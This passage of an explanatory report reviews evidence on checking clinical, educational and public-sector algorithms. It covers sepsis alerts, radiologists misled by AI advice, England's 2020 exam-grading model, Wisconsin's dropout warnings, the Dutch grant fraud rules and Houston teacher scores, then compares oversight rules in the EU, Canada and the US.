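Results also depend on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) silently ran the updated model on 198,494 patient encounters at nine Massachusetts hospitals. Under a definition common in research, 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis, and staff would have had to evaluate 8.7 flagged patients for each true case. Under the definition used for hospital quality reports, 1.2% of encounters involved sepsis, and staff would have had to evaluate about 15 (a positive predictive value of 6.8%).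 A hospital that doesn't settle the definition in advance can choose the one that makes the model look better.

In August 2025, almost three years after the update's release, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original version, according to figures Epic gave Wong and colleagues.

### What staff at the bedside could see

With the error rates found at Michigan, the original model would have flagged 181 of 1,000 patients, 159 of them wrongly, and missed 44 of the 66 with sepsis. Staff would notice the false alerts because each one interrupts somebody. The missed cases are much harder to recognise as a fault in the model, because doctors would diagnose many of those patients in the ordinary way and have no reason to check whether an alert had sounded.

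False alerts can also make staff less responsive to true ones, a problem known as *alert fatigue*. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (2017), a study of primary care by Jessica Ancker and colleagues, found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in a visit. The study was observational, so the difficulty of the visits may explain part of the drop. Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts for the same patient. This would not make the remaining alerts more accurate, but Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour pause would substantially reduce the total.

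An inaccurate alert can still help if the hospital organises the response well. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomized trial of an Epic sepsis alert in MetroHealth's emergency department in Cleveland. For some patients, the alert appeared in the record and also went to a pharmacist. Those patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. Measuring only the alert's sensitivity and positive predictive value would not have shown this benefit.

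Clinicians struggle to detect a tool's consistent errors even when looking at its advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose written cases of breathing failure. Some of the AI advice came from deliberately biased models, one of which leaned towards pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. The biased advice reduced accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly influenced the model made no significant difference. Each clinician saw only a handful of cases, so they had little chance to spot a pattern.

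Reviewers seem to catch more when their whole job is to check doubtful cases. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinician review, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not.

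Some of those reversals may not have corrected errors, since the AI could have sent a request to clinicians because its assessment was uncertain. But the arrangement gave clinicians a specific question and recorded their answers. The public learned the figures only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the records.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, although they had the same image in front of them. The AI was wrong on 12 of the last 40 images, so the experiment shows how much harm one bad suggestion can do, but not how often radiologists would be misled in practice.

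*Care to Explain?* (Drew Prinster and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations can make good advice more persuasive without protecting physicians from bad advice. The study gave 220 physicians, most of them radiologists, chest X-rays with advice they believed came from an AI. Some of the advice marked the suspicious area on the image, and some showed similar images from past cases.

| AI's advice | Correct diagnoses with the area marked | Correct diagnoses with similar past images |
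|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

AI can still help radiologists, despite the results of these experiments. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which an AI sorted the images by risk and marked suspicious areas. Usually only one radiologist read the low-risk images. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers, with 44% fewer readings and a similar false-positive rate.

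A hospital still needs to know whether its own tool performs that well. Its radiologists can't tell from a day's images, because cancers that they and the AI both missed are found months or years later, often at another clinic.

### Labels for clinical algorithms

In 2020 Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label to tell clinicians about a tool's strengths and weaknesses. Their example, for a sepsis model, described how the model worked and how well it had performed, and warned that it might be inaccurate outside its target population, mainly adults not in intensive care. People also call such labels *model cards*.

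A label on Epic's updated sepsis model could warn nurses about first-hour scores without a blood count. A label would be less useful for finding a fault that nobody has measured. One on the care-management algorithm could have stated that it predicted costs, which would give a careful reader a reason to ask about illness, but someone would still have had to compare the scores with health records. Similarly, a label on the first sepsis model might have carried Epic's own accuracy figures, which were much better than those from outside checks.

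No trial seems to have given a label to some clinicians, withheld it from others and compared how they treated patients. The closest evidence is indirect, such as the trial in which a cue combining a tool's overall accuracy with a rating of each piece of advice improved physicians' diagnoses. A label kept on a separate screen does not rate the advice for each case, and a busy nurse may never open it.

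### The US labelling rule

The United States made such information compulsory for many hospital tools, but the requirement is about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme for health-record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, a rule that ONC had finalised in December 2023 required certified software that offered a predictive tool to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

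The list covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, and how the developer had tested and would maintain it. In a February letter opposing the repeal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the list to a nutrition label and argued that it could show whether a tool might produce biased or incorrect conclusions.

According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC proposed in December 2025 to drop the requirement, saying it had not been shown to be clinically useful. ONC released the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. The rule removes the 31 items and developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. In *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, Pennic (2026) writes that developers will also no longer face certification audits of how they monitor a model's performance over time. The old requirement applies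 until the change takes effect on 28 December 2026.

According to Nonalgorithmic, the regulator's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and federal anti-discrimination rules. The first reason is consistent with the lack of evidence that labels change clinical decisions. The last is weaker because many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The projected savings of $1.55 billion are for the whole rule, which also removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria.

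A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the labels' main readers were the hospital teams that buy tools and oversee their safety, not clinicians on a shift. If so, the number of clinicians who opened a label is a poor measure of its value. A better measure would be whether hospitals with the information rejected more bad tools or chose better alert thresholds, but no study seems to have tested this either.

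Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring all 31 items at purchase and again with each update. Some vendors may provide much of it anyway. Dutta and colleagues note that Epic's customers can get full details of how the company developed its updated sepsis model.

### Should every hospital run its own test?

Alexey Youssef and colleagues argue in *External Validation of AI Models in Health Should Be Replaced with Recurring Local Validation* (2023) that hospitals should test models locally and repeatedly, because a result from another hospital can't establish how a model will perform on different patients, with different laboratory routines, or after the next change in treatment. The updated sepsis model's results support this, since its positive predictive value was twice as high at one health system as at another. Wong and colleagues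 also recommend that hospitals check the model on their own patients.

Local tests can also miss problems. The algorithm in the care-management study would have passed if the hospital had checked it against its own patients' costs. The test needs to use an outcome that matters to patients, and hospital staff may not think to question the one the vendor chose.

Many hospitals do not run such tests. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Paige Nong and colleagues, 2025) draws on a national survey. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins and those in larger health systems were more likely to have run these checks. Simply requiring every hospital to test its own tools would be hardest on those with the least money,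 which include many public and rural hospitals.

Small hospitals also have few cases. The Massachusetts study included two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, and together they had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months. If a model caught 60% of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 50% and 70%, and splitting the cases by race would leave too few for a useful comparison.

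Outside help can make local testing more manageable. Staff from Houston's public hospital system worked with researchers from two medical schools to test Epic's sepsis prediction model in two county emergency departments (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has introduced an AI certification that it says should suit small rural clinics as well as large health systems (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*). Certification could give a small hospital a procedure to follow, but the hospital would still need people to carry it out.

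Hospitals without analysts could also share the work. In the 2026 sepsis study, each health system ran the same analysis on its own data, and the researchers compared the results without moving patient records. A state health department or university could write the analysis once, agree on the definition of sepsis with clinicians and help each hospital run it. Small hospitals with similar patients could then combine their counts, and each could keep its own alert threshold.

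## What happened when schools and exam bodies used algorithms?

In England in 2020, an algorithm graded students for exams that most of them never sat. Nobody could check those grades against real results, whereas hospitals can check their predictions that way.

### England's cancelled exams

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would have achieved in each subject, and to rank the students. The estimates were generous. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), using them unchanged would have raised the share of A-level grades at A*, the highest grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. (Students take A levels at about 18, and universities use the grades to choose applicants.) Almost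 all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would do on a good day.

Ofqual therefore used a statistical model to set the grades in all but small classes. The model started with the grades that a school's past students had achieved in the subject. It then adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse than their predecessors in GCSEs, the exams taken at about 16:

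predicted share at a grade or above = past share + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

Here *q* is the share that this year's GCSE results would predict, *p* is the share that past students' GCSE results would have predicted, and *r* is the share of students whose GCSE results were available. Finally, the model assigned the predicted grades in the order of the teacher's ranking. It did not use the teacher's own estimates.

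Ofqual's report describes a school with 89 past results in a subject, of which 17 were an A or A* and 4 were a U, a fail. If the school had a class of 20 this year with GCSE results similar to those of earlier classes, roughly the top four students would get an A or A*. The student ranked last would probably get a U, even if the teacher had expected a C.

Of 718,276 A-level grades, 39.1% (about 281,000) were lower than the teacher's estimate. Most of these were one grade lower, but about 25,000 were at least two grades lower. Only 2.2% of grades were higher than the estimate.

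Ofqual had tested the model on 2019 data. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the model's prediction was within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of students, but an error of one grade can still make a student lose a university place. The test also assumed that teachers' rankings were correct, so it could not measure the harm done when a teacher put two similar students in the wrong order.

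### The exception for small classes

A few past results don't predict the next student's grade well, so Ofqual relied on teachers' estimates where numbers were small. It took the harmonic mean of the number of students this year and the number in the past data, which is low if either number is low. Students received their teachers' estimates if the mean was below 5, grades from the model if it was above 15, and a blend of the two if it was in between. A class of 8 with 24 past students has a harmonic mean of 12, so the teacher's estimates counted for 30% of the predicted grades.

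Ofqual knew this would favour small classes. It could have kept national results level by marking large classes more harshly, but decided this would be unfair to the students in them. As a result, only students in small classes benefited from their teachers' optimism. In Latin, which few schools teach in large classes, the share of students getting an A or A* was 19.7 percentage points above the statistical prediction, compared with 0.4 points in mathematics.

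The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent (fee-charging) schools, but by only 0.3 points at sixth-form and further-education colleges. The small-class rule probably explains much of this difference, though results at each type of school also vary from year to year.

Teachers could do little about any of this. They submitted their rankings in early June, before they knew what grades would result. A teacher with an exceptional student at a school with poor past results could rank that student first but could not raise the grade that came with first place.

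Students received their A-level results on 13 August, and protests began immediately. Four days later, Ofqual announced that every student would get the higher of the teacher's estimate and the model's grade, according to its *Guide to GCSE results for England, 2020* (2020). This raised the grades of students whom the model had marked down, but students whose teachers had estimated strictly now competed for university places with students whose teachers had been generous, which was the problem the model was meant to solve.

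### The statisticians who did not sign

Independent experts had offered to examine the model months earlier. In April, the Royal Statistical Society urged Ofqual to set up an expert advisory group, in *RSS alerts Ofqual to the statistical issues relating to exam grading*. Ofqual formed one, but the Society thought too few of its members were independent of the government and the exam regulators. The Society suggested two of its Fellows, but Ofqual would consider them only if they signed a confidentiality agreement.

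Ofqual's *Non Disclosure Agreement* (2020) required signatories to keep information they received for the project secret for five years. They also could not announce their involvement without Ofqual's permission. The agreement did not cover information that later became public.

The two Fellows never joined the group. In a letter to the UK's statistics regulator on 14 August, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) said the agreement would have stopped them from commenting on the choice of model for years after the results. Ofqual (2020) replied that this was incorrect, because members could comment on anything Ofqual had published, including the details of the model, which it released on results day. It called the agreement a normal and ethical way to let people speak freely and see confidential analyses.

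Ashby and Witherspoon (2020), the Society's president and one of its vice-presidents, answered that the published details were only part of the issue. They said the Fellows would still have been unable to discuss how Ofqual had weighed one aim against another, including who had set the limit on grade inflation and whether that limit was appropriate.

The wording of the agreement supports both sides, because it would have let the Fellows criticise the published formula but not reveal unpublished reasons for choosing it. Ofqual had a good case for secrecy while it was still comparing models, and the Society had already accepted that its Fellows should not give a running commentary or disclose schools' data. Ofqual could have met most of the objection by agreeing that the secrecy about its reasoning would end on results day.

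The delay may have done as much damage as the wording. The Society sent its questions on 13 May and received a reply on 3 July, 51 days later. By then Ofqual had tested its models and schools had submitted their rankings.

Ofqual also declined to publish the full model before the results. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2020) supported this, because schools might have changed their estimates to suit the model, and outsiders might have issued confusing forecasts of the results. The first reason was sound only until early June, when schools finished submitting their estimates. The second is more debatable. Some incorrect forecasts would have worried students, but a school that applied the model to its own classes might also have found absurd grades in time to correct them.

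Even so, the two Fellows might not have prevented the crisis. The government had told Ofqual to keep the pattern of grades similar to other years, and no adviser could change that instruction. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* describes how regulators in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also combined teachers' judgments with past results.

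### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Outsiders had much better evidence about DEWS, Wisconsin's dropout warning system, because the state knew which students had graduated. The Markup reported in its 2023 investigation, *False Alarm*, that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students.

That looks like the opposite of the problem Perdomo and colleagues found, that DEWS could put White students ahead of non-White students at equal risk. Among students with an 80% chance of graduating on time, it scored White students at around 35% and non-White students closer to 60%.

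Both findings can be true. In 2019–20, about 75% of Black students in Wisconsin graduated on time, compared with 94% of White students. More Black students therefore had low scores, including many who went on to graduate. But White students had lower scores than Black students with the same real risk. Correcting the scores would have raised White students' scores the most and removed more of them from the high-risk list. That could have widened the gap in false alarms, so the state would have had to decide which inequality mattered more.

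Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether the warnings helped. DEWS adds a small margin of error to each student's estimated chance of graduating, and labels the student high-risk if the result is below 78.5%. As with OXREC's 50% cut-off, comparing students just above and below this threshold can show the effect of the label itself.

The researchers compared 1,888 students close to the line between the moderate-risk and high-risk categories. They estimated that being labelled high-risk raised a student's chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The label may therefore have helped a great deal or not at all. If the true effect is 4.8 points, a study would need about four times as many students near the line to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The study also provides little evidence about students far below the line, who were at much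 greater risk.

The benefit may be uncertain partly because schools did not know what to do with the warnings. The state offered training sessions and a written guide, and recommended that schools look first at students with a high-risk label. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which draws partly on The Markup's reporting, notes that schools had no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores. No one systematically recorded what help students received, so researchers can't tell whether schools offered too little help or help that didn't work.

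Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the state needed individual scores. Once they knew a student's school and district, individual details improved the predictions only slightly. Five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts in the state. The researchers calculated that directing help by school and district would have raised graduation rates at least as much as DEWS did, for less money and with less data on each child.

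Their calculation assumes that help works equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate, and their argument depends on this assumption. If a tutoring programme helps only students who are failing mathematics, a school still needs to identify them, but it could do so from their grades without a dropout score.

On 12 October 2023 the state withdrew DEWS from the website where schools viewed it. In its notice to districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) said it was pausing the system to explore tools that would meet schools' current needs. The department did not mention false alarms or race, and it told districts to keep using local data to decide which students to help.

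### The Dutch student grant

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant than those who live at home. DUO, the government agency that pays the grants, looks for students who falsely register at another address. From 2012 it used a simple set of rules to decide whom to investigate. The rules gave students a higher risk score if they were younger, attended vocational education rather than university, or lived close to their parents.

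None of the rules mentioned ethnicity, but they indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background. These students were more likely to be in vocational education and to live near their parents, so the rules selected them more often.

DUO's staff used their own judgment to choose whom to visit from the students the algorithm had ranked as risky, and investigators then went to the address to check whether the student lived there. A visit could correct a mistake about one student, for example if investigators found a bedroom full of textbooks, but not the selection itself, because honest students with a migration background still received more visits than other honest students.

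Outsiders noticed the pattern first. In June 2023, journalists from the broadcaster NOS, the investigative group Investico and a higher-education news agency reported that almost all the students whose lawyers they had contacted had a migration background. Students who go to a lawyer may not be typical, so the finding suggested a problem but could not measure its size. DUO stopped using the rules while the education ministry commissioned a review from the accountancy firm PwC.

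PwC reported in March 2024 that the selection had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background, and the minister apologised. The non-profit Algorithm Audit later confirmed the pattern with grouped data from Statistics Netherlands. DUO did not hold data on students' origins, so it could not check its rules for this kind of discrimination without outside help.

In November 2024 the government announced that it would compensate more than 10,000 students and set aside €61 million for this, about €6,000 each. It agreed to refund fines and reclaimed grants even to students who might have broken the rules, because DUO had selected them unlawfully. The formula was simple enough to fit on a page, so comparing selection rates in its first year could have spared the students and the state most of this cost.

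### Teachers' scores in Houston

Houston's school district used a tool called EVAAS, from the software company SAS, to estimate how much each teacher had improved students' test results. This estimate, known as a *value-added* score, compares the progress of a teacher's students with average progress across the state. The district used the scores when deciding which teachers to dismiss.

Teachers could not check their scores because SAS kept its equations and code secret, and the district conceded that the information it gave them was not enough to reproduce a score. Their union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), federal judge Stephen Smith noted that a score could be wrong because of anything from a data-entry mistake to a fault in the code.

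Even a proven mistake was hard to correct. The district had told teachers that changing one teacher's data would mean paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the entire district, which might change everyone else's scores. A principal who knew that a score was based on the wrong students' results therefore could not correct it. Principals also rated teachers separately after watching their lessons, but the teachers alleged that the district pressed principals to make those ratings match the scores. If so, this pressure weakened the only independent evidence for checking the scores.

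Smith allowed the teachers' main claim to go to trial. Public employees who can lose their jobs have a constitutional right to fair procedure, and he found that the teachers had no meaningful way to ensure that their scores were correct. He rejected their argument that the scores were too unreliable to use at all. The ruling therefore did not establish that EVAAS was inaccurate or that any teacher had been wrongly dismissed.

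In October 2017 the district settled without a trial, agreeing not to dismiss teachers on the basis of value-added scores that they could not verify. Bloch-Wehba (2020), in *Access to Algorithms*, observes that people who challenge government algorithms want to know how the decision was made as much as they want to change it. Unusually, the settlement met the teachers' demand by limiting how the district could use the scores, without disclosing the formula.

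### When staff can't change the result

Training cannot help operators correct a tool's output if they cannot override it, as was the case for England's teachers and Houston's principals. Either someone had to find the faults before the results were used, or the people affected needed a way to appeal.

Training could have helped in England earlier, when teachers were estimating grades and ranking students. If they had practised on past students whose results were known, they might have learned how far their "good day" predictions exceeded typical performance. Ofqual said it had no opportunity to set up national guidance of this kind in 2020. Consistent estimates would have reduced the need for a model to correct them, although practice would not have shown a teacher which of two similar students to rank higher.

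Wisconsin's counselors were free to ignore a red label, which marked a student as at risk, but recognising a false alarm only saved them time. To help a student who really was at risk, they needed to have tutoring, transport or other support available. Other warning systems have had similarly modest results. Perdomo and colleagues describe a randomized trial in 73 schools in the American Midwest, with about 38,000 students. After a year, schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence, but the system had no effect on suspensions or on the share of students with low grades.

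General AI courses for teachers do not address either problem. In June 2025, for example, England's Department for Education published free AI training materials for school staff, but they deal mainly with generative AI, such as chatbots that help to plan lessons. A teacher can see and delete a chatbot's bad answer but cannot do the same with a grade that a regulator has calculated.

Before a district trains counselors to interpret a dropout score, it could ask them what they would do differently for a student with a red label. If they have no answer, the training money would be better spent on support for students. If they would offer a support program but don't have enough places for everyone who qualifies, the district could assign the places by lottery among students with similar scores and record who received them. After four years it would know whether the support had worked, which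 Wisconsin still did not know after running DEWS for more than a decade.

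## What do current laws and government rules require?

Four sets of rules cover most of this topic. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems it classes as high-risk, and EU data-protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. Canada has a directive for its federal departments, and the United States has a memorandum for its federal agencies.

| | EU AI Act | EU data-protection law | Canadian directive | US memorandum |
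|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may inspect | National regulators; outside assessors for some biometric and medical tools | Data-protection authorities | Experts whom the department selects | A reviewer within the agency |
| What they may see | Documentation and data; source code as a last resort | Personal data, equipment and any information they need | What the department shows them; it must keep the right to test vendors' software | What the agency has, which may not include the code |
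| Who needs training | Staff who oversee a high-risk tool | No explicit rule, but a human reviewer must be competent | Staff who use tools at the higher impact levels | Operators of high-impact tools |
| In what | The tool's limits, its output and automation bias | Enough to reconsider the decision | The tool's design and functions | That particular tool and its risks |
| What happens on a breach | Fines for companies; each country decides whether to fine public bodies | Orders and compensation; each country decides whether to fine public bodies | Internal government measures | The agency must stop using the tool |

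None of the four requires someone outside government to audit every important tool, and none requires staff to practise on cases that a tool gets wrong.

### Tools and agencies outside the rules

The AI Act does not cover software that only applies rules written by people. BOSCO, the Spanish subsidy software, would almost certainly be exempt, and the scoring rules used by the Dutch student-grant agency probably would be too. OXREC is harder to classify. A computer calculated its weights from data, but European Commission guidelines from 2025 exclude some basic statistical methods.

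The US memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), also excludes software that follows only human-defined rules, but treats no system as too simple to count as AI. (Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, or OMB, which oversees federal agencies for the White House.) The Canadian directive is broader, covering any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment in an administrative decision, including rule-based systems. That breadth is sensible, because simple rules like those for the Dutch grants can do as much harm as a complicated model.

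The North American rules have a different gap because they bind only federal bodies. Canada's provinces run most of its schools and hospitals, and American states and localities run most schools, courts and police forces. The US memorandum therefore applies to a veterans' hospital or an immigration agency, but not to Wisconsin's dropout score, Wisconsin courts' use of COMPAS or Houston's teacher scores.

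The AI Act applies to public bodies at every level. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating what students have learned, deciding who qualifies for benefits, predicting reoffending and identifying people by their faces. It is less clear whether a dropout score like DEWS would count as high-risk, because the education entries concern admission, assessment and monitoring for cheating in exams.

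### What the AI Act asks of staff

The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the developer and the agency. The developer must design a high-risk tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the tool. The developer's instructions must state how accurate the tool is, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The instructions can include only the failures that the developer has found.

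The agency must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An operator who has to follow the tool's output, as the electricity companies' staff did with BOSCO, would lack the required authority, however well trained. But the Act sets no minimum hours of training and does not require the agency to measure whether its staff catch errors. An agency could plausibly claim to comply after warning everyone about automation bias. Yet in the Berlin spacecraft experiment, most students who received only a warning were unprepared for the aid's first failure.

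The rule is stricter for tools that identify people remotely, such as face recognition. At least two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can lift this requirement for police and border work if they consider the double check disproportionate.

A looser duty covers staff who work with any kind of AI. From February 2025, organisations had to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced this wording in July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff", but do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The stated reason for the change is that the old duty burdened organisations, particularly smaller enterprises.

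The change makes it easier for a school to comply by offering teachers one short course. This may not matter much for safety, because little evidence shows that general AI literacy protects people from a tool's errors. The duty to put trained people with authority in charge of high-risk tools is more useful. Its wording is unchanged, but it now starts later.

### Who checks the developer's work

Under the European Union's 2026 regulation, most developers of high-risk public-sector tools will assess their own products. The developer of a reoffending score, for example, will test it, write the documentation and declare that it complies. An agency that builds its own tool will do the same. Biometric tools are the only ones on the regulation's list of high-risk uses that can need an outside assessor. Hospital tools that count as medical devices follow separate rules, which often require one.

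Self-assessment is better than no assessment, since a duty to document tests might have led the Dutch probation services to notice that OXREC's formulas were swapped. But a self-assessment may be unreliable if the organisation is bad at testing its software.

National regulators can inspect a tool once it is in use. They may see its documentation and the data the developer used to train and test it. They can demand the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and have found that the other evidence and tests are not enough. A regulator could have found OXREC's main fault without the code, by comparing the software's scores with the published formula. But a fault like the one in New York's DNA program, which an expert found by examining the code, could take longer to discover under this rule.

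Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents. Under the original Act, they could request them directly and only had to inform the regulator. The European Union changed this in 2026, and they now ask the regulator, which must get the documents from the developer or the agency if necessary. They keep any direct powers under other laws. The new route could help a small equality body that a vendor might ignore, but a slow regulator could delay its request.

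Another 2026 amendment could help agencies that, like the Dutch student-grant agency, lack the data to check their tools for discrimination. Agencies that use AI may now process sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, provided that other data would not be enough and that they delete the sensitive data afterwards. The amendment does not require them to check for bias. It also forbids other parties from accessing the data, and a strict reading would include outside auditors. Independent auditors may be better off using grouped statistics, like those that revealed the problem with the Dutch rules.

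### High-risk duties start in 2027, or 2030

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone tools, such as reoffending scores, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. It blamed delays in writing the technical standards and setting up national authorities. This reasoning makes some sense, since developers can't easily certify a tool against standards that don't exist, and the duties would have little effect if no authority could enforce them.

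Older tools have even longer to comply. The final text keeps the 2 August 2030 deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that are already on the market or in service when the duties begin. A stand-alone tool that a court starts using in November 2027 will therefore have almost three years to comply, while one that first appears a month later must comply at once.

The grace period applies to the type and model, not to the individual buyer. A police force that buys an existing product in 2029 can therefore still use the later deadline if the design has not changed significantly. A significant change ends the grace period, so an agency with a flawed tool may prefer a small repair to a redesign. The 2030 date at least limits this for public authorities, but private users of older tools have no final deadline.

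Data-protection law, anti-discrimination law and the Act's bans on certain uses of AI continue to apply in the meantime.

### When does a person count as involved?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A separate directive has a similar rule for police and criminal justice.

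Organisations could easily avoid the rule if any human signature counted. In 2018 guidelines, Europe's data-protection authorities warned them against "fabricating human involvement". The person reviewing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. England's 2020 exam grades would probably fail that test for students in large classes, because nobody reviewed each student's work and changed the model's grade.

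The EU's Court of Justice made the rule harder to avoid in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score can be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If courts apply this reasoning to public services, they will have to consider both whether operators are free to ignore a score and how much weight they give it. Courts can't judge that weight only from how often operators agree with the score, but a record of operators' opinions before they saw it would be good evidence.

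Data-protection law also helps people find out how a tool treated them. An Austrian woman had been unable to get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result. A company that considers this information a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which decides what the person may see. The New Jersey court in *Pickett* took a similar approach to secret DNA software.

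The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, by contrast, permits solely automated decisions more widely than before, provided that people are told about them and can comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health records. The law defines a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", so British agencies also have to consider what their operators actually do.

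### Canada ties both safeguards to risk

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to consult qualified outside experts before launching a tool, publish the review or a plain-language summary, and train employees. The amount of review and training required depends on the tool's impact level.

A department works out a tool's impact level with a questionnaire. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the questionnaire has weighted questions about the tool's design, algorithm, data and impact, and about the type of decision. The total score places the tool at a level from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high impact). The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* states that putting the required safeguards in place does not lower the level, so a department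 can't use a training course as a reason to skip the review.

The main requirements in April 2024 were as follows.

| Impact level | Expert review | Staff training | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | The tool may |
| 2 | At least one expert | Documentation on the tool's design and functions | The tool may |
| 3 | At least one expert | Documentation and a course | A person |
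| 4 | At least two experts | Documentation, repeated courses and a check that staff completed them | A person |

The directive also requires departments that license commercial software to secure the right to test it and to let outsiders audit it. Having these rights in advance would have avoided much of the argument in several of the trade secret cases.

The review is weaker than a fully independent audit. The department answers the questionnaire itself, so it influences the level. It also chooses the reviewers, who can be experts from another part of government or a contractor. The reviewers work before launch, so they can't measure how the tool performs in use. A department could also publish the tool's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts, but publication did not expose the faults in OXREC's software.

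The training rules have a similar limit. Level 4 requires checking that staff have finished the course, but not that they can recognise when the tool is wrong.

Outsiders also have little evidence of how well departments comply. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, stakeholders asked for open data on compliance and a framework for peer review. The Secretariat left training requirements to future reviews. The directive is a good model as written, but its results are mostly unknown without figures on how many tools have been reviewed or what reviewers found.

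### What US agencies must do

US memorandum M-25-21, dated 3 April 2025, replaced a similar one from the Biden administration. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. Tools that diagnose patients, identify criminal suspects or assess the risk of reoffending count as high-impact by default.

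Before using such a tool, an agency must test it. If the agency has no access to the source code, model or data, it can query the tool and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. The second option provides weak evidence, because the vendor runs the test and could adjust the answers.

The agency must also write an impact assessment and have it reviewed by someone in the agency who was not involved in developing the tool. The reviewer's comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk. This gives the official a useful second opinion, but both work for the agency, which may want to use the tool.

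The memorandum is more specific about training than the AI Act's literacy duty. Operators need periodic training and assessment, and the training should cover the system they use and how they use it. A nurse in a veterans' hospital should learn about the hospital's own sepsis model, not only about AI in general. The memorandum does not mention failure cases, although it would be hard to teach operators to manage a tool's risks without using such cases.

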